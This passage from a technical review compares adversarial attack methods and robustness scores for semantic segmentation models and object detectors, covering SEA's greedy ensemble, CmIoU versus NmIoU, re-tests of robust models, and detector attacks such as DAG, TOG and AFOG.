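Attack B gives the lower IoU on both images. Using it on both gives a pooled IoU of (50 + 20)/(150 + 400), or 0.127. Using A on image 1 and B on image 2 lowers the pooled IoU to (40 + 20)/(100 + 400), or 0.120, even though A does less damage than B to image 1 on its own.

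On image 1, switching from attack A to attack B adds 10 pixels to the overlap and 50 to the union, a ratio of 0.2. This switch lowers the pooled IoU if it was above 0.2 and raises it if it was below. Attack B on image 2 has already brought the pooled IoU below 0.2, so the switch raises it. If the tester had only attack A for image 2, B would be the better choice for image 1, with a pooled IoU of 0.45 instead of 0.48.

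### The greedy selection in SEA

Croce and colleagues combine their three losses in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It attacks every image once with each of the Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced masked losses, using 300 steps per run. The Pascal VOC validation set has 1,449 images, so there are 3^1449 ways to choose one result per image. This is too many to try, so SEA uses a greedy search.

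For every image and attack, the tester stores the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class. The search starts by assigning to all images the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack if that lowers the mIoU of the whole test set. It repeats this in a new random order until a full round brings no improvement. Croce and colleagues report that 5 to 10 rounds are typically enough. The search takes almost no time compared with the attacks, because it only adds and subtracts stored counts.

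In the two-image example, the search starts with B on both images, which gives a score of 0.127. Switching image 1 to A lowers the score to 0.120, so the search keeps the change. Switching image 2 to A would raise it to 0.48, so image 2 keeps B. The next round changes nothing, and the search ends.

With one class, this procedure always finds the best combination, because if no single switch lowers the ratio, no group of switches can. With many classes, a switch can lower the IoU of one class and raise that of another, so the search may stop at a combination that can be improved only by making several switches at once. The result is still an upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, since every chosen image lies within the perturbation budget.

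On the robust UPerNet model for Pascal VOC at 8/255, the best single loss reduced pixel accuracy to 73.9%, and SEA reduced it to 71.7%. The best single loss reduced mIoU to 38.4%, and SEA reduced it to 34.6%. At 4/255, the ensemble hardly helped. Accuracy was 88.6% with SEA and 88.7% with the best single loss, and mIoU was 64.9% with both.

Croce and colleagues also checked whether more computation would lower the scores at 8/255. Leaving out any one of the three losses raised mIoU by at most 0.6 points. Increasing the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. These losses therefore seem unlikely to lower this model's scores much further, although a different kind of attack might.

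### Two ways of averaging IoU

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, distinguish two scores that other papers often call by the same name. Let TP, FP and FN be the pixel counts for class s in image i, with K classes and n images. The usual score pools the counts of each class over the test set:

CmIoU = (1/K) · Σ_s [ Σ_i TP_{s,i} / Σ_i (TP_{s,i} + FP_{s,i} + FN_{s,i}) ]

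The other score computes IoU within each image and then averages:

NmIoU = (1/(n·K)) · Σ_i Σ_s [ TP_{s,i} / (TP_{s,i} + FP_{s,i} + FN_{s,i}) ]

A high CmIoU can hide the loss of many small objects because the score pools pixels across images. For example, one photograph might contain a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. If the model correctly labels 9,000 pixels of the large bird and misses the small one, without any false positives, the CmIoU of the class is 9,000/10,100, or 0.89. The NmIoU is the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45. If the model instead misses the large bird and correctly labels 90 pixels of the small one, CmIoU falls to 0.01 and NmIoU is still 0.45. NmIoU gives each image equal weight, but if a large and a small bird appear in the same photograph, it pools their pixels just as CmIoU does.

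Testers don't need a greedy search to find the worst NmIoU over several attacks. Each image contributes its own term, so they can again take the lowest score for each image.

In NmIoU, a class that is in neither an image nor the model's prediction gives 0/0. Testers normally leave such classes out of the average, because if they counted as zero, an image with three of Pascal VOC's 21 classes could score at most 3/21. But if the model labels a single pixel "cat" in a photograph without cats, the fraction becomes 0/1, and "cat" enters the image's average as a zero. A few stray pixels can therefore lower NmIoU a great deal while barely changing CmIoU or pixel accuracy.

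### Testing 22 robust models again

Robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy on clean images, but some published segmentation models seemed to gain robustness with almost no loss of ordinary performance. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the tests had been too weak, and attacked 22 supposedly robust models with ten attacks at 8/255 on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes.

Four of the ten attacks came from an earlier version of SEA. Two more each ran for 200 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. One used summed cross-entropy as its loss, and the other used a cosine loss. The remaining four came from three methods that look for the smallest perturbation causing a given amount of damage. The testers ran one of these methods at two step sizes. If a method's final perturbation exceeded the budget, they shrank it to fit.

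The models came from four methods of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answer for the attacked images. PGD-AT uses plain PGD, SegPGD-AT uses SegPGD, and DDC-AT adds extra branches to the network for attacked images. These three originally used half clean and half attacked images, and Halmosi and colleagues trained further PGD-AT and SegPGD-AT models on attacked images only. The fourth method, which Croce and colleagues call PIR-AT, starts from an ImageNet classifier that is already robust and then trains the segmentation model on images attacked with PGD. Halmosi and colleagues call the two PIR-AT models they tested SEA-AT, although SEA was not used in the training.

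Under attack, none of the twelve models trained on half clean and half attacked images scored above 0.51% on pixel accuracy, CmIoU or NmIoU. Halmosi and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify nearly all pixels. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT resisted perturbations of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for an ordinary model. Both values are below one colour level, the smallest change that a normal image file can store.

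Other tests support this result for DDC-AT. Croce and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT model at only 2/255 and reduced its pixel accuracy to 0.2% with SEA, compared with 3.9% with SegPGD and 7.1% with CosPGD. The evidence for SegPGD-AT is less direct. Gu and colleagues reported an mIoU of 17.0% for their model at 8/255 after 100 steps of SegPGD, but never released the model. Halmosi and colleagues therefore trained their own versions with the original code, and those versions fell to about zero.

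Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but greatly reduced performance on clean images. On Pascal VOC, the PSPNet model trained this way with PGD kept a pixel accuracy of 39.25% and a CmIoU of 5.37% under attack. Its CmIoU on clean images was 24.31%, compared with 68.87% for the ordinary model. Results were better on Cityscapes, where a PSPNet trained with SegPGD had a CmIoU of 20.29% under attack and 31.19% on clean images. In an earlier study of Cityscapes models, *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) had already identified training only on attacked images as the key to any robustness.

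No attack was the strongest in every case. Halmosi and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3 model for Cityscapes with SegPGD, using only attacked images. Summed cross-entropy with Adam reduced its NmIoU to 23.11%, while the best of the four SEA losses reduced it only to 25.14%. On the same architecture trained with PGD instead, the best SEA loss was stronger, reducing NmIoU to 17.15%, compared with 20.66% for summed cross-entropy. On the smaller of the two SEA-AT models, one of the SEA losses did the most damage to 87% of the images.

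### Size bias and the background class

The SEA-AT models were the most robust in the study, but how robust they appear depends on which score is used. The table gives the results, in per cent, for SEA-AT-Tiny, the smaller model. For the foreground columns, Halmosi and colleagues excluded pixels whose true label is "background".

| Score | All pixels, clean | All pixels, attacked | Foreground, clean | Foreground, attacked |
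|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 | 71.84 | 86.39 | 52.99 |
| CmIoU | 72.09 | 32.79 | 79.68 | 43.14 |
| NmIoU | 74.07 | 13.20 | 42.29 | 7.31 |

Over all pixels, the model kept almost half of its CmIoU but less than a fifth of its NmIoU. By contrast, the models from the other training methods had a higher NmIoU than CmIoU under attack. Halmosi and colleagues propose that the SEA-AT models have a size bias, staying more accurate on large objects under attack than on small ones. The predicted label maps for two example photographs offer some support, since the attacks erased the small birds from the maps completely but left much of the large bird.

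However, size bias can't be the whole explanation for the low NmIoU. The study's supplement gives scores for each attack separately, and even the weakest attack lowered the NmIoU of SEA-AT-Tiny from 74.07% to 20.02%, while pixel accuracy fell only from 92.75% to 92.37% and CmIoU from 72.09% to 69.07%. If a photograph contains background and one small object, and the background has an IoU of 0.9, the image still scores 0.45 when the model misses the object completely. A score of 0.20 would require two or three more classes with an IoU of zero.

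Stray labels for classes that aren't in the photograph could have this effect, and so could a difference in how the testers scored clean and attacked images. Whatever the cause, it did not affect all models, since the same attack lowered the NmIoU of the PSPNet trained on PGD-attacked images by only 3.71 points, from 37.01% to 33.30%. The 13.20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many small objects SEA-AT-Tiny loses. A tester can measure that loss better by grouping the objects by size and computing a score for each group.

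Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74%, and no attack could lower it. This useless model would score higher than SEA-AT-Tiny does under attack. Its CmIoU, however, would be only 0.74/21, or 3.5%, compared with 32.79% for SEA-AT-Tiny. Some models in the study came close to this extreme. The PSPNet trained with PGD only on attacked images had a pixel accuracy of 79.26% on clean images but labelled only 40.59% of the foreground pixels correctly.

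Leaving out the background can raise a score. Under attack, SEA-AT-Tiny's CmIoU is 43.14% on the foreground, higher than on all pixels. When the model mistakes a patch of background for a bird, the patch counts as a false positive for "bird" in the full score but is excluded from the foreground score, which therefore omits one of the two ways an attack can lower IoU. This error would matter for a robot that brakes when it detects people, because it could brake for people who aren't there.

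### One family of models, two verdicts

Croce and colleagues present their PIR-AT models as the most robust available, while Halmosi and colleagues conclude from the NmIoU that the same family has "a very low level of robustness". The two groups' results at 8/255 are much closer than their conclusions are. The next table gives these results as percentages for all pixels, with mIoU computed as CmIoU.

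| Model and score | Croce and colleagues, clean | Croce and colleagues, attacked | Halmosi and colleagues, clean | Halmosi and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, pixel accuracy | 92.7 | 71.7 | 92.75 | 71.84 |
| Tiny, mIoU | 75.2 | 34.6 | 72.09 | 32.79 |
| Small, pixel accuracy | 93.1 | 71.0 | 93.10 | 70.57 |
| Small, mIoU | 76.6 | 36.4 | 73.53 | 32.66 |

The pixel accuracies agree to within half a point. Halmosi and colleagues report an mIoU under attack that is 1.8 points lower for the tiny model and 3.7 points lower for the small one. But their mIoU is already 3.1 points lower for both models on clean images, so the attacks probably don't cause most of the difference.

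The two groups prepare the images differently, which may explain the gap on clean images. Croce and colleagues resize each photograph to 512 × 512 pixels, which distorts its proportions, then crop it to the central 473 × 473 pixels. Halmosi and colleagues keep the proportions and attack the whole photograph. They give 512 pixels as the length of the longer side in their main text but of the shorter side in their supplement, so the exact size of the objects is unclear.

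The attack sets also differ. Halmosi and colleagues used a version of SEA with four losses: the SegPGD loss, the masked loss, the Jensen-Shannon loss and a masked loss computed on rescaled logits. The published version keeps the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses and replaces the other two with the balanced masked loss, which is usually the strongest single attack on mIoU. The ten attacks Halmosi and colleagues used did not include this one, which would probably have lowered their CmIoU further.

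Their way of combining attacks can also miss the lowest CmIoU. Even when they report CmIoU, they choose the attack with the lowest mIoU for each image, which does not always give the lowest pooled score. Their PSPNet for Pascal VOC, trained with PGD on attacked images only, had a CmIoU of 5.34% when one attack was used on every image and 5.37% under the combination of all ten. The difference is tiny, but a true minimum over ten attacks cannot be higher than the result of any one of them. A greedy search over the same results would have avoided this.

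Most of the disagreement thus comes from the choice of score. The PIR-AT models are clearly more robust by CmIoU than the others that Halmosi and colleagues tested on Pascal VOC, none of which kept more than 6.2%. The difference nearly vanishes by NmIoU, with SEA-AT-Tiny keeping 13.20% and a PSPNet trained only on images attacked with SegPGD keeping 13.31%. But the SEA-AT models' low NmIoU may come partly from stray pixels or from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence about their robustness than their CmIoU.

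The classifier that training starts from also affects these scores. Croce and colleagues trained the tiny model from both a robust ImageNet classifier and an ordinary one, using the same number of steps and epochs. At 8/255, SEA reduced mIoU to 34.6% for the model trained from the robust classifier and to 28.2% for the one trained from the ordinary classifier.

### The missing black-box attack

All the attacks in SEA use the tested model's gradients, so SEA may overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs. Croce and colleagues name the lack of such an attack as a limitation of SEA and leave designing an efficient one to future work.

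Gradient masking is reportedly not a problem, typically, for models that have had adversarial training, but DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training, is a reason for caution. Halmosi and Jelasity concluded that its apparent robustness came only from obfuscated gradients, which they exposed by attacking the network's internal features as well as its output. SEA later broke DDC-AT using gradients of the output alone. A black-box attack was therefore unnecessary here, but the next defence may mask its gradients more effectively.

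Transfer attacks are a possible substitute because they don't need the tested model's gradients. Croce and colleagues tested them on a PIR-AT model for ADE20K with an mIoU of 28.7% on clean images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, perturbations from an ordinary model reduced mIoU to 28.0%, and those from an adversarially trained model reduced it to 23.8%. SEA, which used the tested model's gradients, reduced it to 5.4%. If a transfer attack had done more damage than SEA, it would have proved that SEA was missing more damaging perturbations. SEA's stronger result is reassuring but doesn't rule this out, because perturbations often transfer badly even when no gradients are masked.

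In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to make adversarial perturbations transfer better between segmentation models. They see two obstacles. Segmentation models use context to correct local errors; a motorcycle, for example, helps them recognise its rider. Different models also rely on different parts of the same image, so a perturbation fitted to one model may miss the parts that matter to another.

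SegTrans therefore computes the perturbation on fragments of the image. It divides the image into equal cells, keeps a random rectangle in each cell and sets everything else to zero. At each step it makes several copies with different rectangles and uses the gradients from all of them. With masks m₁ to m_T and a substitute model g, the attack maximises

Σⱼ CE( g((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y )

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The perturbation δ has to work on many incomplete versions of the scene, so it depends less on context and on the details of one model. In experiments with four segmentation architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, the rate of successful transfer was on average 8.55% higher than with the best earlier methods.

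SegTrans could strengthen the check that Croce and colleagues made, but it doesn't replace a black-box attack on the tested model itself, because its success still depends on how closely the substitute resembles that model. A tester might improve it by replacing its summed cross-entropy with one of the newer losses. For classifiers, Square Attack avoids the need for a substitute by trying random changes directly on the tested model. For segmentation, each trial would return a map of labels instead of a single label, and the search would need a rule for which changes to keep when some pixels become wrong and others become right again.

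## Attack objectives for object detectors

An object detector may report two boxes for an image and forty for a slightly altered copy, whereas a segmentation model always gives each pixel one label. An attack on a detector therefore needs a loss that covers boxes that disappear, appear, move or change class. It also has to work around the processing steps that decide which boxes the user sees, because these steps have no useful gradient.

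### From an image to a list of boxes

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how YOLOv3, a fast detector that many attack papers use as a test case, detects objects. YOLOv3 lays grids of different resolutions over the image, and each grid cell produces several candidate boxes, starting from template shapes called anchors. For candidate i, the network outputs the box's centre, width and height, an objectness score Ĉᵢ, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and a probability p̂ᵢ(c) for each class c. The candidate's confidence is the largest value of Ĉᵢ · p̂ᵢ(c) across the classes. For example, if the objectness score is 0.9 and the most probable class is "car" at 0.8, the confidence is 0.72.

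The detector deletes all candidate boxes below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident one and deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU. It repeats this with the next most confident remaining box until every box has been kept or deleted.

YOLOv3 and SSD are one-stage detectors, which produce all their boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN has two stages. First, a region proposal network picks out regions that may contain an object, and NMS removes near-duplicates. Then a second part of the network classifies each remaining region and adjusts its box.

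Detection transformers follow a third design, which began with DETR in 2020. A backbone network turns the image into a grid of features, and an encoder uses attention to relate features at different locations. A decoder then turns each of a fixed number of learned queries into one box with class probabilities, including one for "no object". Training assigns each object to a single query, so most of these models don't need NMS.

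In all three designs, gradients pass from the scores and box coordinates back to the image's pixel values, but not through the decision to keep or delete a box. Most small changes to the image don't affect that decision, and the rest reverse it abruptly. Attacks therefore compute their loss on the candidate boxes before thresholding and NMS, but they succeed only if their effect remains after both steps. Faster R-CNN makes another such decision in the middle of the network, when it selects regions.

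### Three losses and the matching problem

Detectors normally learn from a weighted sum of three losses. In the form that Winter and colleagues give, they are:

L_cls = −Σ_{i∈M} Σ_c yᵢ(c) · log p̂ᵢ(c)

L_loc = Σ_{i∈M} Σⱼ s(bᵢⱼ − b̂ᵢⱼ)

L_obj = −Σᵢ [ oᵢ · log Ĉᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) · log(1 − Ĉᵢ) ]

M is the set of candidates matched to a true object. The classification loss L_cls compares a candidate's class probabilities with the true class, for which yᵢ(c) is 1. The localisation loss L_loc compares the four numbers of the predicted box, b̂ᵢⱼ, with those of the true box, bᵢⱼ. If z is the error, s(z) is z²/2 when |z| < 1 and |z| − ½ otherwise. The objectness loss L_obj covers all candidates, and oᵢ is 1 for matched candidates and 0 for the rest.

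Like segmentation losses, these losses have a weakness as attack objectives because they keep rising after a prediction is already wrong. If a predicted box matches an object 100 pixels wide and then shifts sideways by d pixels, its IoU is (100 − d)/(100 + d). At 34 pixels the IoU is below 0.5, so the box counts as wrong at that threshold. The localisation loss keeps growing as the box moves further, so an attack may keep pushing this box instead of one that is still correct.

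Matching causes a more serious problem. YOLOv3 assigns each true object to one candidate according to the object's centre and its overlap with the anchors. Neither depends on the colour values, so the matching stays the same throughout an attack. Suppose a car has two overlapping candidates, A and B, and YOLOv3 assigns the car to A and treats B as background. The table shows the objectness loss for the clean image and two possible attack results, assuming equal weights for matched and unmatched candidates, a class probability near 1 and a confidence threshold of 0.5.

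| Image | Objectness of A | Objectness of B | L_obj | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.46 | A finds the car |
| Attack result 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 6.91 | B finds the car |
| Attack result 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.41 | The detector misses the car |

Attack result 1 has by far the higher loss, but the detector still finds the car if B's box fits it well enough. B should have been background, so maximising the loss raises B's score, which works against making the car disappear. A tester who only maximises the training loss can therefore miss the worst failure.

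DETR pairs queries with objects one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total matching cost for the current predictions. If the attack recomputes this pairing at every step, a query that takes over detecting the car becomes the car's new match, and the next steps reduce that query's score too. This removes part of the problem, but the loss still rises when unmatched queries report objects, and the gradient can change abruptly when the pairing changes.

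### DAG and the changing proposals

The first widely used attack on detectors ran into a version of this problem in 2017. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated detection as many classification tasks, one for each proposed region. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), gives each region n a random wrong label l′ₙ in place of its correct label lₙ and minimises

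L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ) − f(l′ₙ) ]

where f is the region's logit for a class. Each step uses only the regions that the model still classifies correctly, much like the masked loss for segmentation that Croce and colleagues proposed six years later. DAG rescales the gradient so that no colour value changes by more than half a level, adds it to the image and repeats this up to 150 times.

At first, the attack was unreliable on Faster R-CNN. Altering the image changed which regions the region proposal network proposed, and the model could still classify the new regions correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked more regions. They raised the IoU threshold for the first round of NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of regions per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any new region then lay within a few pixels of one that the attack had already covered.

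DAG reduced mAP from 72.07% to 3.36% on the most accurate of the four Faster R-CNN models tested. Randomly shuffling the values of the same perturbations left mAP at 71.97%, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes, not their size. DAG has no fixed budget ε, so its score does not come from a search within a stated ball. It also targets only regions that overlap a true object and to which the detector assigns some confidence for that object's class, so it doesn't try to make the detector report objects in empty parts of the scene.

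The attack in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the boxes again at every step and changes only the pixels inside them to increase the sum of the three detector losses. It therefore follows a box that moves, but it doesn't change pixels outside the current boxes, even those that would have helped to create a false object.

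### Missed objects, invented objects and wrong classes

Chow and colleagues' TOG family of attacks has a separate objective for each type of failure. The tester specifies a target list of detections O* and a loss L*, then runs PGD with the sign of the step reversed to reduce L*.

To make objects disappear, the tester leaves the target list empty and uses the ordinary training loss for L*. No candidate then has a match, so the classification and localisation losses are zero and only −Σ log(1 − Ĉᵢ) remains. Each term's derivative with respect to the candidate's objectness logit is Ĉᵢ. A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 therefore has ninety times the weight of one at 0.01, and the attack concentrates on boxes that the detector still reports. In the car example, it would lower the scores of both A and B.

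To invent objects, the attack uses the model's detections on the clean image as the target list, in place of the true boxes, and sets L* to the negative of the training loss, so that it maximises that loss. The attack raises the objectness of background candidates, which normally far outnumber matched ones, until the detector reports false objects all over the image. These false boxes lower average precision only if they rank above some of the correct ones.

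To make the detector assign wrong classes, the tester keeps the clean detections but replaces their labels, then minimises the training loss. The localisation and objectness terms keep the boxes in place. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), a follow-up to TOG, defines a mislabelling attack as one that leaves the set of correct boxes intact. The new label can be the second most probable class or the least probable one.

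The table shows mAP in per cent after 10 attack steps of 2/255 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. YOLOv3-D and YOLOv3-M have different backbones, and the two SSD models differ in input size. COCO is a large set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Missed objects | Invented objects | Second most probable class | Least probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
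| Pascal VOC, YOLOv3-D | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| Pascal VOC, YOLOv3-M | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| Pascal VOC, SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| Pascal VOC, SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| COCO, YOLOv3-D | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

The most damaging objective depends on the detector. On YOLOv3-D, making objects disappear works best, but on SSD512 it leaves almost thirteen times as much mAP as pushing predictions towards the least probable labels. On COCO, maximising the training loss leaves more than eleven times as much mAP as making objects disappear, as expected from the matching problem.

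### Shifted boxes and slow detection

A detector can also find the right object but put the box in the wrong place. An attack could cause this by raising the localisation loss until the box has moved far enough. ShiftAttack, as Winter and colleagues describe it, instead raises the confidence of candidate boxes that fit the object poorly until NMS keeps them over the better ones.

Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and a detector proposes two boxes of the same size as the car. Box A is 8 pixels too far to the right and has a confidence of 0.9. Box B is 38 pixels too far to the right and has a confidence of 0.3. A's IoU with the car is 0.85, B's is 0.45, and their IoU with each other is 0.54. With an NMS threshold of 0.5, the detector normally keeps A and deletes B. If an attack raises B's confidence to 0.95 without moving either box, NMS keeps B and deletes A. If a correct detection requires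 an IoU of at least 0.5 with the car, the car now counts as missed and B as a false detection.

Daedalus defeats NMS in another way, by shrinking the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap. Two boxes at the same height, each 100 pixels wide and with centres 20 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS deletes one. If both shrink to a width of 20 pixels, they only touch, so NMS keeps both. Across the image, this produces a dense mass of false detections.

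Phantom Sponges also creates objects that don't exist, but its main purpose is to slow the detector down. When NMS removes no boxes, it has to compare every pair, so n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A hundred boxes need 4,950 comparisons, and ten thousand need about 50 million. The attack computes one perturbation for use on any image, and it can preserve the detection of real objects.

An attack meant to delay a detector has to raise as many candidate boxes as possible above the confidence threshold, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) processes only those. To keep the real objects detectable, the objective also needs a term that protects their boxes. Mean average precision may then hardly change, even though a vehicle receives the list of obstacles too late. A tester therefore has to measure processing time to detect this failure, which cannot occur in the same form in a transformer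 without NMS.

### AFOG and tests on detection transformers

Attacks that exploit anchors, region proposals or NMS have little to work with in a detection transformer. For such models, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, developed the Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient attack, or AFOG. Its general version adds a loss for the boxes to a loss for the classes. It also learns a weight for every pixel along with the perturbation:

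xₖ = Π( x + Aₖ ⊙ Pₖ )

P is the perturbation, A is the map of weights, which starts at 1 everywhere, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. A colour value with a perturbation of 4 levels and a weight of 1.5 changes by 6 levels. The projection Π still enforces the budget ε, so the weights only redistribute the change. Across the models tested, the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average, measured as the relative difference in mAP under attack.

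AFOG-V aims to make the detector miss objects, so its target is an empty list of detections. AFOG-F aims to make the detector report objects that aren't there. It takes the detector's predictions on the clean image without applying the confidence threshold, sets the likelihood of each to 1, and uses this much longer list as its target.

The attack in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) targets the encoder's attention logits instead of using a detection loss. Each location has a row of these logits, which determine how strongly it draws on every other location. The attack records the rows for locations inside detected objects, then uses PGD to push them towards a corrupted version. In the dispersion variant, all logits in a corrupted row are equal, so the location draws evenly on the whole image. The attack doesn't need to match boxes to objects.

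The next table gives both studies' COCO results as mAP in per cent. All attacks used 10 steps and a budget of 8/255. DINO is a successor to DETR whose encoder reads from a few learned points instead of every location. The DINO rows differ in their backbones. A dash means Jayasundara and colleagues did not test the model.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG, general | AFOG-V, missed | AFOG-F, invented | Dispersion |
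|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | – |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | – |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | – |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
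| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | – |

The general version of AFOG overstates the robustness of DETA, a variant that brought NMS back. DETA appears by far the most robust of these detectors under that attack, with 25.6% mAP, but AFOG-V reduces this to 3.7%. AlignDETR's lead disappears in the same way. Judged by their lowest results, all twelve detectors fall between 0.9% and 4.1%, so the large differences under the general attack reflect its loss more than the detectors' robustness.

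Yahn and colleagues found that when AFOG failed, it was mostly on the main subject of the picture. In one photograph, the map gave high weights to a distant person, and the detector reported many false objects there but still found the person in the foreground. A loss summed over all boxes can rise without changing the detection of the most important object.

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack only with general AFOG and describe it as the strongest so far on both encoder types. The table supports this for the two DETR models, but AFOG-V leaves a lower mAP than dispersion on all six DINO models that both groups tested. Another of their corrupted targets, which reverses the order of the logits, reduced the Swin-L model's mAP to 1.4%, lower than AFOG-V did. Their attack on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone was much weaker when it worked on the attention weights after the softmax instead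 of the logits, leaving an mAP of 8.0% instead of 1.0%. Gradients shrink as they pass back through the softmax, so where a tester defines the loss can matter as much as its aim.

Older attacks cause most of the accuracy loss that newer ones cause on these models. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) ran PGD on the classification loss alone, with 10 steps and a budget of 10/255. Average precision for DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 42.0% to 7.0% on COCO and from 37.8% to 3.4% on KITTI, a road-scene dataset. General AFOG reduced average precision on COCO to 4.1% with a smaller budget, probably in part because it also attacks the boxes.

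Another attack targets DETR's decoder, which makes predictions after each of its layers. Over 200 steps, it balances the sum of the box losses from the final and intermediate layers against the size of the change to the image. On COCO, it reduced the score of the largest of the four models tested to 3.4%, compared with 6.3% for PGD, but it was weaker than PGD on the ResNet-50 model and on all four models on KITTI. It has no fixed perturbation budget and makes less visible changes than PGD, so the two attacks' results don't measure the same worst case.

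### What an attack ensemble would need

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for classifiers, and SEA combines several losses for segmentation. Object detectors apparently had no accepted equivalent in February 2026, when Winter and colleagues wrote that the field lacked any standardised evaluation. In August, Jayasundara and colleagues still took their baseline figures from the AFOG paper and compared single attacks. Testers in late 2026 will therefore probably have to build their own ensemble.

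A test of an object detector would need at least one attack for each type of failure. The results for SSD512 and DETA show how misleading a single objective can be, even when the tester only wants to report mAP. There are already vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling losses that work on several architectures, but an attack on box positions may have to be adapted to the detector's NMS. Delay would need a separate score, because a slow but correct answer doesn't lower mAP.

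The ensemble would also need more steps than most of these studies used. Ten steps are enough to bring an ordinary detector's score close to zero, where a better attack can hardly lower it, but Gu and colleagues' segmentation results showed that ten can be far too few against a robustly trained model. The tables above cover only ordinary detectors, so they don't show which objective would be strongest against a robust one, or how many steps it would need.

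The step size also affects the attack's strength. Nazeri and colleagues, who use ε for the step size of their PGD, tried 0.03 and 0.1 (about 8/255 and 26/255). The larger step exceeds the allowed range of 20/255, so a colour value jumps from one end of its range to the other whenever its gradient changes sign. Even so, the larger step was stronger on every model, and reduced the ResNet-50 model's average precision to 7.0%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller step. This setting would have been hard to guess in advance, which is a good reason to use an optimiser such as Auto-PGD that adjusts the step during the run.

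TOG and AFOG use the model's predictions on the clean image as labels, because an attacker may not know the true labels. A tester does know them and should use them instead. If a detector mistakes a lorry for a bus, an attack that pushes the prediction away from "bus" may correct the error and raise the detector's score.

To guard against gradient masking, the ensemble could include an attack that uses no gradients. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) presents one that needs only the boxes and top scores left after NMS. It can respond directly to changes in the final detections, including those caused by steps that have no gradient.

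## Scoring object detectors under attack

Most tests of object detectors measure the damage from an attack as a fall in mean average precision (mAP). This score depends on how the predicted boxes rank by confidence, so some errors change it a lot, while others that can be just as serious for a user barely change it.

### Invented boxes and average precision

Suppose a photograph shows two cars, and the detector finds them with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Precision is 1 at both recall levels, so average precision (AP) is 1. An attack then adds eight false cars with a confidence of 0.95 and leaves the two correct boxes unchanged. The false boxes now rank above the real cars, which come ninth and tenth, where precision is 1/9 and 2/10. Testers usually interpolate, giving each recall level the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. Both levels then count as 0.2, so AP falls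 to 0.2 although the detector still finds both cars.

If the eight false boxes have a confidence of 0.5 instead, they rank below the real cars and AP stays at 1. The user of a deployed detector sees only the boxes above a fixed confidence threshold, not this ranking. With a threshold of 0.4, the user gets the same ten boxes in both cases, although AP is 0.2 in one and 1 in the other.

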